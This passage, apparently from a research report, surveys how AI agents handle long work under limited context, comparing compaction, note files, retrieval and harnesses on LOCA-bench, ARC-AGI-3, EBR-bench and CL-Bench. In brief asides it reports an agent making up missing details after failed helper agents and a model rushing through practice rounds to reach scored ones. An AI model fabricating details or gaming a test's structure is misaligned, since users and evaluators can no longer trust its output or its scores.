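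An agent with a week-long horizon might complete some projects that would take a person months. Cotra argues that long work tends to split into parts. Several engineers could not usefully share the repair of one failing test, because each action depends on the one before. A day's work on a simple browser game divides a little more easily, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually divides well, so a team would finish it sooner than one person. Cotra therefore doubts that many tasks are intrinsically a year long, and reports a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

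If most long projects are collections of week-long tasks, difficulty may rise very little beyond a certain length, much as Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Horizons could then rise sharply after a fairly small improvement in the models. Cotra imagines manager agents that divide up a project, worker agents that each complete a part, and records good enough that no single agent has to understand the whole. By early 2026, agents given a very precise specification had already written a working compiler for the C programming language, which would take a person many weeks or months.

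Cotra expects that dividing long projects into smaller tasks probably won't fully work in general. People on a team rely on a shared understanding of the project that their task lists never fully capture, and dividing six months of work precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Agents can keep far more detailed records than people have the patience to keep. Whether those records can make up for the missing understanding depends on how well an agent can use a long record, or a summary of one, when it takes over work it has not seen before.

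## Experiments on limited context

An agent can lose information from a long record because the text no longer fits in the context window, or because the model overlooks or misreads text that does fit. A larger window helps with the first problem but can make the second worse.

### When the text no longer fits

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without pausing would fill a one-million-token window in about five and a half hours, and about 13 such windows in three days. Real agents spend some of their time waiting for commands to finish, which slows this down. But opened files and command output also fill the window, and one large file can take up as much space as an hour of writing.

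Very large context windows require a lot of computation and memory because of attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. Standard attention compares every token with all earlier tokens, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. That is 5 billion for 100,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, and the model repeats them in each of its many layers. Caching avoids redoing old comparisons at every call, but writing the millionth token still takes ten times as many comparisons as writing the 100,000th, and the computer has to hold data about all the earlier tokens in fast memory. Some models use variants of attention that skip some comparisons, which reduces computation but risks missing a connection between distant passages.

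Developers therefore shorten the record, and every method loses some information. The crudest method, rolling truncation, drops the oldest messages once the record passes a set length, however important they were.

Clearing old tool output is more selective. The agent keeps its own messages and can often recover the cleared output by running a command again, but this takes time and tokens, and it doesn't work if the file or web page has since changed. Clearing also changes the early part of the prompt, so the provider can no longer reuse its cached results for anything after that point.

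Compaction keeps the main conclusions but loses any details the model leaves out of its summary. An agent that works for days compacts its record many times, and each new summary draws on the previous one. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving ten. Frequent compaction also doesn't necessarily save money. When Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compact at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the text it read per game fell from 46.4 million tokens to 24.3 million, but the bill hardly changed because the model could reuse less cached text, which costs a tenth as much as new text.

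Note files survive compaction, but the agent must judge during the work what will matter later, and keeping notes takes effort. Fox and colleagues measured that effort on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules. With no record except its own files, GPT-5.5 spent 30% of its tool calls on writing files and another 29% on navigating them. Its score fell from 24.0% to 19.9% when the researchers wiped the files after every call, so keeping the files raised its score by about four points.

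With retrieval, the harness stores the whole record in pieces and represents the meaning of each piece as a list of numbers. It then fetches the pieces whose numbers are closest to those of the current question. The agent doesn't have to choose what to keep, but the pieces most similar to a question aren't always the ones needed to answer it. In the database migration, a question about unpaid invoices would probably bring back other text about invoices, not Wednesday's discovery about birthdays.

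An agent that can write code can instead search a complete log, counting, filtering and comparing entries while loading only the answer into its context window. A log stored by the harness keeps every action and result, but it includes the agent's reasons only if the harness saves those too.

### When the text fits but the model uses it badly

Researchers call the loss of accuracy on longer inputs context rot. *Context Rot* (2025), by the retrieval company Chroma, is an early demonstration of it. The paper tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that stayed equally simple as the input grew.

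In one test, Chroma hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered. All the models became less reliable as the text grew, and they declined faster when the question and answer were less similar in meaning. Accuracy fell further when Chroma added a sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong, such as writing advice from a professor when the question was about advice from a classmate. The models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in a logical order.

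Chroma also asked 306 questions about chat histories. Each model was given either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Chroma did not identify why the models did worse with the full history, and all of these models are now well out of date.

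*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text closer to the records that agents produce. A program played a guessing game in which each round gave clues about a hidden Pokémon, and models then answered questions about transcripts of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Grok 4.1 scored above 50% at 2 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, and at 1 million Gemini scored below 40% and GPT-4.1 below 30%.

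Apart from the effect of total length, Fang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when a model had to go through more text to collect the evidence for an answer. In transcripts of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68% of questions correctly when the evidence spanned about 500 tokens, 47% at 2,000, 36% at 3,000 and 25% at 11,000. The questions differed in other ways too, so the span may not account for the whole drop. But the pattern fits Chroma's finding that retrieving a single hidden sentence is an easy case.

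Fang and colleagues added a standard retrieval system and three more elaborate memory systems to Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, but at most transcript lengths the model did better by reading the transcript directly. Incomplete retrieval is a problem in this game because every clue rules out some candidates, so a system that returns most of the clues can still fail to rule out a wrong Pokémon.

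In both studies the models only read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested models as agents on 15 office tasks, using simulated versions of services such as email, calendars and online shops. One task was to collect a student's final exams from emails and course pages and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the researchers increased the information in the accounts and files from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Each model attempted 75 versions of the tasks at each length. The table gives the percentage each model completed.

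| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Both kinds of loss contribute to these declines. At 128K, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, so the harness kept cutting off the earliest text and Claude had to fetch it again. Gemini had plenty of room in its window, yet its success rate also fell by two thirds between 8K and 128K. Its runs at 128K averaged only 101,000 tokens, which suggests that it often stopped before it had read everything it needed.

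Zeng and colleagues found examples of this in the transcripts. One agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and concluded that none existed. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Agents also forgot instructions, such as one to keep an existing file's column names.

The longer versions probably also involve more work, since the agent has more courses, products or messages to check. This could explain much of Claude's early decline. If its 4% failure rate at 8K came from a constant chance of error per token of material, its success rate would be 72% at 64K, not far above the actual 65%. At 128K it would be 52%, well above the actual 34%, but at that length Claude's records no longer fitted in its window. Chroma's tests isolate context rot better, because only the irrelevant text grew.

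Zeng and colleagues then tried several remedies at 128K.

| Added to the harness | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3 | 38.7 | 10.7 |
| Clearing old tool output | 24.0 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| Compaction | 24.0 | 36.0 | 13.3 |
| Notice of remaining window space | 33.3 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Note files | 30.7 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| Calling tools from code | 30.7 | 49.3 | 24.0 |

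One run in 75 equals 1.3 points, so clearing and compaction made almost no measurable difference. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, this is weak evidence about compaction itself, because the harness compacted only records longer than 200,000 tokens and each model's average run was shorter.

Calling tools from code was the only addition that clearly helped all three models. The model writes a script that calls the tools, goes through the results and returns only what the model needs. A script can request every page of a product catalogue, so the agent is less likely to stop after the first hundred items, and most of the catalogue never enters the context window. GPT-5.2's average run also fell from 141,000 tokens to 102,000.

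The models in LOCA-bench are about a year old, but Fox and colleagues' compaction experiments give some evidence about newer ones. When the agent had no stored log to search, GPT-5.5 did steadily worse as the researchers lowered the compaction threshold from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, and Kimi K3 lost more than five points when they lowered it from a million to 100,000. If context rot were the main problem, scores should have risen when the harness compacted the agent's record earlier. On these games, losing old text seems to have done more harm than keeping it in view, though the researchers ran the smaller settings only once.

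### The same model in different harnesses

The nonprofit ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well an agent learns in an unfamiliar environment. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting. To score a level, the number of actions a typical person takes is divided by the number the agent takes, and the result is squared and capped at 115%. An agent that completes a level with twice as many actions as a typical person gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

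GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to ARC Prize's harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

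OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize then began reporting two results for some models. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort on a set of unpublished games.

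| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

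The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, although news reports usually compare them. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. On games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

Astra generally did better with more reasoning in the Standard harness, while the amount of reasoning made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter harness. A plausible reason is that extra thinking at each move partly replaces the earlier thinking that the Standard harness discards. The score of 35.2% with no reasoning doesn't fit this pattern, since it is twice the score at low effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so this result may be partly due to chance.

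The gap persists in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, at 81.2%.

Fox and colleagues changed a different part of the harness. Their system, PRO-LONG, is an ordinary coding agent with an added log. After each action, the harness appends the action, the agent's short plan and the resulting board to the log, which the agent can search using text queries and Python programs. The comparison agent had the same model and tools but no log. It had to rely on the current board, whatever remained in its context window and any files it wrote itself.

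On the public games, with at most 500 actions each, the log raised GPT-5.5's score from 24.0% to 41.2%. The average gain across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 was 18 points, and it came mostly from games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In one maze game with two blocks that move together, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. The log made little difference in games where a player can see nearly everything that matters, as one would expect if it worked by supplying memory.

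A stored log helped little without a good way to search it. When GPT-5.5 could only open and read the log, it scored 23.1%, slightly less than the agent that had a full set of tools but no log. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. Some of the gain from Python probably came from better planning, since agents also used it to simulate the games and search for routes.

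With the log available, the size of the context window had little effect on scores. GPT-5.5 scored 44.3% when the harness compacted the context at 64,000 tokens and 41.2% when it did so at 244,000, a difference within the margin of error. The log sometimes exceeded 320,000 lines.

Fox and colleagues also let agents play five games of NetHack in a row in the same dungeon and kept the log from one game to the next. The score is the estimated chance that a human player who got as far as the agent would go on to win. GPT-5.6's best score in five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The log helped only modestly in the first game, when there was no earlier game to search.

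### Model or harness?

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's result to the software around it. The 36-point gain at maximum effort partly supports this, since the weights were the same in both conditions. Astra could evidently solve the games, but the Standard harness did not provide something it needed.

But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% in July with the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, while Astra scored 98.6%. The games were different, and ARC Prize considers the public ones harder, but it generally expects scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other. Most of the 60-point difference must therefore come from the model. The best score with ARC Prize's own harness has also risen quickly, from 0.5% in March to 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in December.

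A better harness can also make up for a weaker model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, in which the agent writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against the recorded history and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Schema's score benefits from retrying games that went badly and counting the better result. The harness also supplies a method for discovering the rules, so the score reflects much more than memory.

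ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which condition is fairer. ARC Prize argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep, and that a common interface makes it possible to compare different companies' models directly. OpenAI argues that it trains and deploys its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning doesn't represent normal use.

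Both results are relevant to multi-day work. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer would use, but an agent that fills 13 context windows in three days can't keep all its reasoning in view under any harness. After each reset, it depends on what it wrote down. The Standard harness tests at every move how well an agent can work from its notes, and Astra's result of 62.7% shows that its notes were a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them.

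A harness also helps only if the model can use it. In LOCA-bench, note files improved GPT-5.2's results and appeared to lower DeepSeek's. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of tasks in the researchers' simple harness but only 26.7% in Anthropic's more elaborate Claude Agent. In some runs it created helper agents without giving them the tools they needed, used up much of its context window on their failed attempts and then made up some of the missing details. But Claude completed 49.3% of tasks with Anthropic's system for calling tools from code, compared with 40.0% with the researchers' version. Zeng and colleagues think Anthropic's version probably matches Claude's training more closely. If so, a harness's good results may be partly due to the model's training rather than the harness's design.

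The ARC-AGI-3 results may overstate how much better records would help elsewhere. The games follow fixed rules, and the harness records the complete board after every action, so the log contains nearly everything the agent has been able to observe. A complete log of the database migration would contain Wednesday's investigation of the birthdays, and a search for "1900-01-01" would find it. But on Friday the agent would run that search only if the payment dates already looked wrong.

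## Experiments on learning from repeated play of one game

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a benchmark called EBR-bench to test whether agents improve with practice, as people do. A model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers many times and takes notes, and Epoch scores only the last few playthroughs. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) presented the first results on 1 July, but the results have almost reversed since then.

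### How the benchmark works

In Earthborne Rangers, players explore a wilderness, overcome obstacles and pursue objectives. The game is obscure, so models probably didn't memorise good strategies during training. It consists almost entirely of cards and needs little spatial reasoning, so a model that reads images poorly can still do well. Players must also plan at two levels, by building a deck before they start and then deciding each turn how to use it.

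Epoch uses only the first five in-game days of a campaign that can last 25. An experienced human player takes two to four hours to play this segment, so ten playthroughs take 20 to 40 hours. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

A player can complete up to 21 objectives in the five days, including missions, rewards and notable events, and the agent has to discover which ones count. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the agent gets a short version of the rules in its prompt, the full rulebook in a file, a tool for looking up cards, a map and a folder for notes. Epoch at first compared agents with one experienced player, who had recently completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Epoch roughly guessed that beginners would complete between zero and eight on their first attempt, mostly towards the lower end.

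In the July version, each model played 10 or 30 times, and its final score was its average score over the last fifth of those playthroughs. The prompt included this scoring rule, so the agent could use the first 8 or 24 playthroughs to experiment. The harness compacted the record whenever it reached 250,000 tokens, which happened several times in a single playthrough. By the second playthrough, the agent therefore had little left from the first except a summary and its own notes.

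### No improvement in July 2026

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the game 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below 20. Epoch still expected their first attempts to beat those of many beginners. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they were better from the first playthrough.

A final score alone doesn't show whether a model learned from playing or was already good at the start. Suppose one model completes eight objectives in both its first and tenth playthroughs, while another goes from two to seven. The first model ranks higher on final score even though only the second improved. The second might be the better choice for a long job unlike anything in its training.

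The agents' main tactical mistakes involved fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue moves cards from the top of a player's deck to a separate pile, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out, so the deck represents the player's health, remaining time and resources. An expert deals with each threat using few resources before pursuing an objective, but the agents often rushed ahead and lost cards.

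| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

These figures fit a simple formula. If a player starts the day with 24 cards, uses one each round and loses f more to fatigue, the day lasts 24/(1 + f) rounds. The expert completed 20 objectives, which over 75 rounds is one every 3.75 rounds. An agent that matched this pace but had only 39 rounds would complete about ten. Fatigue alone could therefore limit the models to about half of the expert's score, and 30 playthroughs of practice did not reduce their fatigue.

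The agents also tried few strategies. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest, so choosing a deck is the most important decision in a playthrough. Epoch sorted decks into 32 types by their main cards. In the practice playthroughs, every model used one type at least half the time, and at least one model used the same type every time.

If four of the 32 types were strong, an agent that tried eight different types at random would find at least one strong type about 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an agent that picked one type and kept it. An agent that tries more types gets less practice with each deck and may play a strong one too badly to notice its strength. But 24 unscored playthroughs are enough to try many decks and then practise with the best. Gemini instead ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the scored ones.

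Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8 yet scored lower, so exploring more was evidently not enough. An agent that tries a new deck also has to work out whether the deck or its own play caused the result, and record the answer in a usable form.

To test whether poor notes were the main problem, Epoch gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary ten-playthrough runs. Epoch called this gain modest because the guide was close to an answer key. It later wrote a guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to take, which produced a larger gain. The agents seem to have found explicit steps easier to follow than general advice, which they had to apply to each new situation. Their own notes would have needed to be similarly specific to help as much.

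### Was the test fair to the models?

The July estimates came from only one to three runs per model, and Epoch warned that they were noisy. GPT-5.2, for example, might have been about as good as GPT-5.5. With so few runs, Epoch could easily have missed a gain of one objective, but not a steady climb towards 20. Later in July, Epoch began running each model at least ten times and still found no clear benefit from practice.

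A better harness might have helped. Epoch used a simple one, in which the agent could not run code or search a complete record of its earlier playthroughs. In Fox and colleagues' NetHack experiment, such a record helped GPT-5.6 do better over five games. But Epoch also informally tried code execution and the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, and saw no significant improvement.

Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, reviewed EBR-bench for Epoch at the end of July. It praised the game but thought the set-up held the agents back. The agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Generality Labs suggested that Epoch make agents reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before compaction, and compact between playthroughs instead of during them.

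Epoch AI declined all three suggestions because it wants to measure whether agents can organise their notes and cope with compaction without such help. It accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. The disagreement resembles the one between ARC Prize and OpenAI over harnesses. A company that wants good results would adopt the auditors' suggestions, and a warning about remaining space in the context window helped Gemini 3 Flash in LOCA-bench. But an agent that needs someone to schedule its note-taking is less useful on a job where nobody knows in advance what it will need to remember.

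### Measuring learning separately from skill

On 27 July, Epoch introduced a learning score that subtracts what a model can do without practice:

learning score = best of two scored playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

To measure performance without practice, Epoch starts a new run with only two playthroughs and tells the agent to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the average after practice minus this baseline, so a model that averages 11 objectives after practice and 10 without it has a learning score of 1.

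Both terms of the learning score have to use the better of two playthroughs, because that choice raises the average even if the player never improves. If scores vary with a standard deviation of three objectives, the better of two playthroughs is on average about 1.7 objectives above a typical one. Comparing it with a single early playthrough would make an agent that learned nothing appear to improve. During the short run, the agent can still learn from its first playthrough before its second, so the learning score may slightly understate the total amount learned.

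At the time of the audit, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. A negative score means the agent did worse after practice than without it. Epoch attributes these results to poor notes, and a wrong lesson recorded in the first playthrough could well mislead the agent in all the later ones.

By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models had learning scores between 2 and 3. Epoch had stopped its runs of 18 playthroughs because the extra practice made too little difference to justify its cost.

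Epoch also replaced its single expert with a group of 15 people, whom it paid $30 an hour to play for up to 60 hours each between 15 July and 15 August. They came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and their experience with such games varied. Two dropped out early. The others used a text interface similar to the agents' and had up to ten playthroughs, with the last two scored. To finish sooner, they had to announce beforehand that their next two playthroughs would count, so nobody could stop after a lucky result and keep it as their score. The best score was 21, the maximum.

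Epoch could not reset people's memories, so it measured their learning as the difference between their last two playthroughs and their first two. This may overstate human learning, because people knew that their first playthroughs would not count, whereas an agent in a two-playthrough run tries to score well immediately. Epoch reviewed the human transcripts and found that participants made an earnest effort from the start, so this effect may be small. Participants who already knew the game would have had less room to improve, which biases the average downward.

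### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

Scores rose sharply in September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's October update, as summarized on the staff page of Benjamin Ou, a researcher who works on the benchmark. It exploited one overpowered card to bypass much of the game's fatigue management and travel planning. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had worked out how to exploit it fully.

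Epoch banned the card on 22 September and removed it from the reference files because it wants to measure whether a model learns many aspects of the game, and a model that finds this card can ignore most of them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, credits Astra with a creative discovery, and Epoch accepts that the strategy was legitimate. The best human participant had used it too. Finding the card could count as learning if the agent found it by experimenting and then refined its use. A perfect score can't show whether the agent did this or saw the card's potential as soon as it read the description.

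The ban had no significant effect on the scores of several other leading models that Epoch tested, so older scores should remain roughly comparable. The comparison with people is less fair, because the participants finished before the ban and at least the best of them benefited from the card, while newer models have to play without it.

Epoch also tried teams of agents, hoping they would explore more. A head agent can play the game itself or assign playthroughs to up to four helpers, which can play at the same time. The scored playthroughs stay locked until all practice is finished. Four helpers could test four different decks without filling one another's context windows. But the head agent still has to assign different decks, and each helper has to report what it learned clearly enough for another agent to use.

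### Learning almost as much as people

The newest models are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and they learn almost as much from practice as people do. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou lists Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 among them. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only in November 2026, so the title published in July was out of date within months.

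Ou's claim of a "first" seems to conflict with the gain of five objectives that Epoch reported for Opus 5.5 in October. The most likely explanation is that Opus 5.5 made its gain outside the default setting, perhaps with the card allowed or with a team of agents. In that case, the newer models would be the first to improve this much while playing alone and without the card. The gains of 2 to 3 objectives in October also suggest that learning improved over several generations of models rather than appearing suddenly in these three.

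"Almost as much as people" refers to how much the models improve. It does not mean that they play almost as well as the best people, or that they learn equally fast from a given amount of experience in other games. Epoch AI reports that leading models have, on average, scored above the median participant since Astra's release, and that they occasionally match the best. A model that starts well can reach that level with little learning.

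### What changed between July and December?

Epoch and the auditors agree that only compaction summaries and the agent's notes could plausibly carry lessons from one playthrough to the next. The newer models must therefore be writing more useful summaries or notes, using them better, or both.

A larger context window can't explain the improvement in the Gemini models. Under the rules Epoch has used since September, they compact their context at 250,000 tokens, the same threshold as the models that did not improve in July. A larger limit might not have helped those earlier models. In August, Epoch compared a limit of 250,000 tokens with one of about 90% of each model's full window. GPT-5.5 completed 2.8 more objectives with the smaller limit, and Opus 4.8 completed 0.7 more. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 had done worse at 64,000 tokens than at 244,000, so an intermediate limit may work best for it.

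The exception is Claude Fable 5, which completed 2.5 fewer objectives with the smaller limit, so Epoch lets Fable models use about 90% of their context window. Some of Fable 5.2's improvement may come from this larger limit. But if a playthrough fills a 250,000-token record at least twice, ten playthroughs produce around five million tokens or more, so even Fable 5.2 would have to carry most of its early lessons forward in summaries and notes.

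Better notes are the best-supported explanation. Epoch found that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. But these models differ in many other ways, and Epoch has not tested the explanation directly by having agents play without notes or compaction. It considers that test impractical because a single playthrough already needs several compactions. Its two-playthrough runs involve much less note-taking, but also less practice.

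The evidence is less clear on how much the newer models have improved at using notes. In July, Epoch asked whether agents would go through a period when they could benefit from someone else's notes but not write equally good ones. The larger gain from the step-by-step guide, when practice brought none, suggests that the models of mid-2026 were in roughly that position. A useful next experiment would be to give Opus 4.8 the notes that Fable 5.2 writes after eight playthroughs. If Opus 4.8 then played much better, its own notes were probably the main obstacle. If it hardly improved, it probably could not put good advice into practice.

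Training is presumably why newer models are better at these things, but Epoch's experiments can't show which part of the training matters. In July, Epoch thought that AI companies could probably improve their models' play by training on similar games, but hadn't made this a priority. Leading models have since become much better at another card game, Slay the Spire, and win more than 90% of games at its easiest setting (Chen 2026, *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*). General skill at card games should mainly raise a model's first score. It could also help the model learn, because a model that understands why a round went badly can write a better note about it.

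The benchmark has also changed since July. Epoch now tells agents what score an expert can reach and states more clearly that they must discover the objectives themselves. It has also fixed a bug in the game. Each change could have made practice more productive. Running GPT-5.5 again under the current rules would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

EBR-bench also offers unusually good conditions for learning, because the agent gets eight unscored attempts at the same five days, with the same rules and objectives each time. A company would rarely let an agent practice by migrating one database eight times. The agent would more likely migrate eight different databases, and a note about 1 January 1900 might help with one and mislead it on the next.

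## Experiments on learning across related tasks

An agent's tasks at work usually differ but share something, such as one company's code or one customer's data. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents improve over a series of such tasks. Its benchmark, CL-Bench, covers six domains: fixing bugs in two code projects, answering questions about a database, mapping which radio channels are in use, estimating survival rates for a fictional disease, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker.

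The tasks in each domain share a hidden structure. The poker opponents, for example, follow fixed strategies, and one of them calls every bet. The agent isn't told these strategies and can't have learned them in training, so it has to work them out from earlier hands.

### A database that changes halfway

In the database domain, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews and can run up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. For example, a correct answer scores 0.8 if the agent needs three queries, and 1 if it already knows enough to answer without any.

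The database is deliberately confusing. Electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", and a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two product groups. Question 8 is how many electronics purchases were verified. An agent that remembers the table and column names needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent that starts afresh needs two or three.

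After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column stays, so a query that uses it still runs and returns a believable but outdated price. The migration also adds a column for verified purchases in office products, but fills it in for only 70% of the rows. Lessons that let the agent use fewer queries in the first half can now produce wrong answers, and the researchers don't tell it which ones still hold.

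### How CL-Bench measures learning

Asawa and colleagues run each system in two ways, once with its experience carried forward and once with a fresh start on every task. The gain is the difference in reward:

gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

This has the same purpose as the learning score in EBR-bench. But the six domains have different units, since poker rewards are profits per hand, counted in big blinds (a forced bet of ten chips), and forecasting rewards depend on percentage errors. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the headroom, the most that the system could still have gained:

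normalized gain = (reward with experience − reward without experience) / (maximum reward − reward without experience)

On the database questions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without it. It gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, a normalized gain of 43.6%.

### Plain context compared with memory systems

The simplest system keeps the whole record in the context window for as long as it fits. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average normalized gain, 25.4%. The same model reached 18.2% when it instead kept a notepad and updated it at every turn. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and revises it after each task, reached 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and was the most expensive system, at $62.80 for a full run.

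Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but their totals for each domain are more mixed. The table shows these totals converted to normalized gains, in percent. Mem0 is a system that automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step.

| Domain | Sonnet 4.6, plain | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, plain | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
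|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71 | 75 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Database questions | 25 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Radio channels | 24 | 23 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | 23 | 8 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Disease studies | 7 | 16 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 25.4 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |
| Cost of a full run | $30.40 | $31.50 | $18.40 | $18.30 | $62.80 |

With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as plain context on average and better on the database and bug tasks. The notepad was slightly better than plain context at sales forecasting, but in poker Sonnet won 115 big blinds with its notes and 317 when it played every hand without notes. The results support the narrower conclusion that ACE did badly and no memory system clearly beat plain context.

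Nearly half of Sonnet's average comes from sales forecasting, and without that domain the average would be 16%. Unlike in the other domains, the agent's files in forecasting persist from one year to the next, while the company deletes its old sales data. An agent that saves each year's data therefore has more to work with later, even if it has learned nothing else. In the disease studies and poker, most systems gained little or nothing.

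The series are also fairly short, with 12 to 120 tasks each. Plain context works best when the whole record fits in the window, and the record of several days of continuous work would not fit.

In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Some scores had changed since the paper. Sonnet with plain context was tied with Claude Code at 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 was ahead of plain context, at 22.4% to 18.9%. Between July and December, models went from not improving at all on EBR-bench to improving almost as much as humans, so the CL-Bench results may well understate what the newest models can do.

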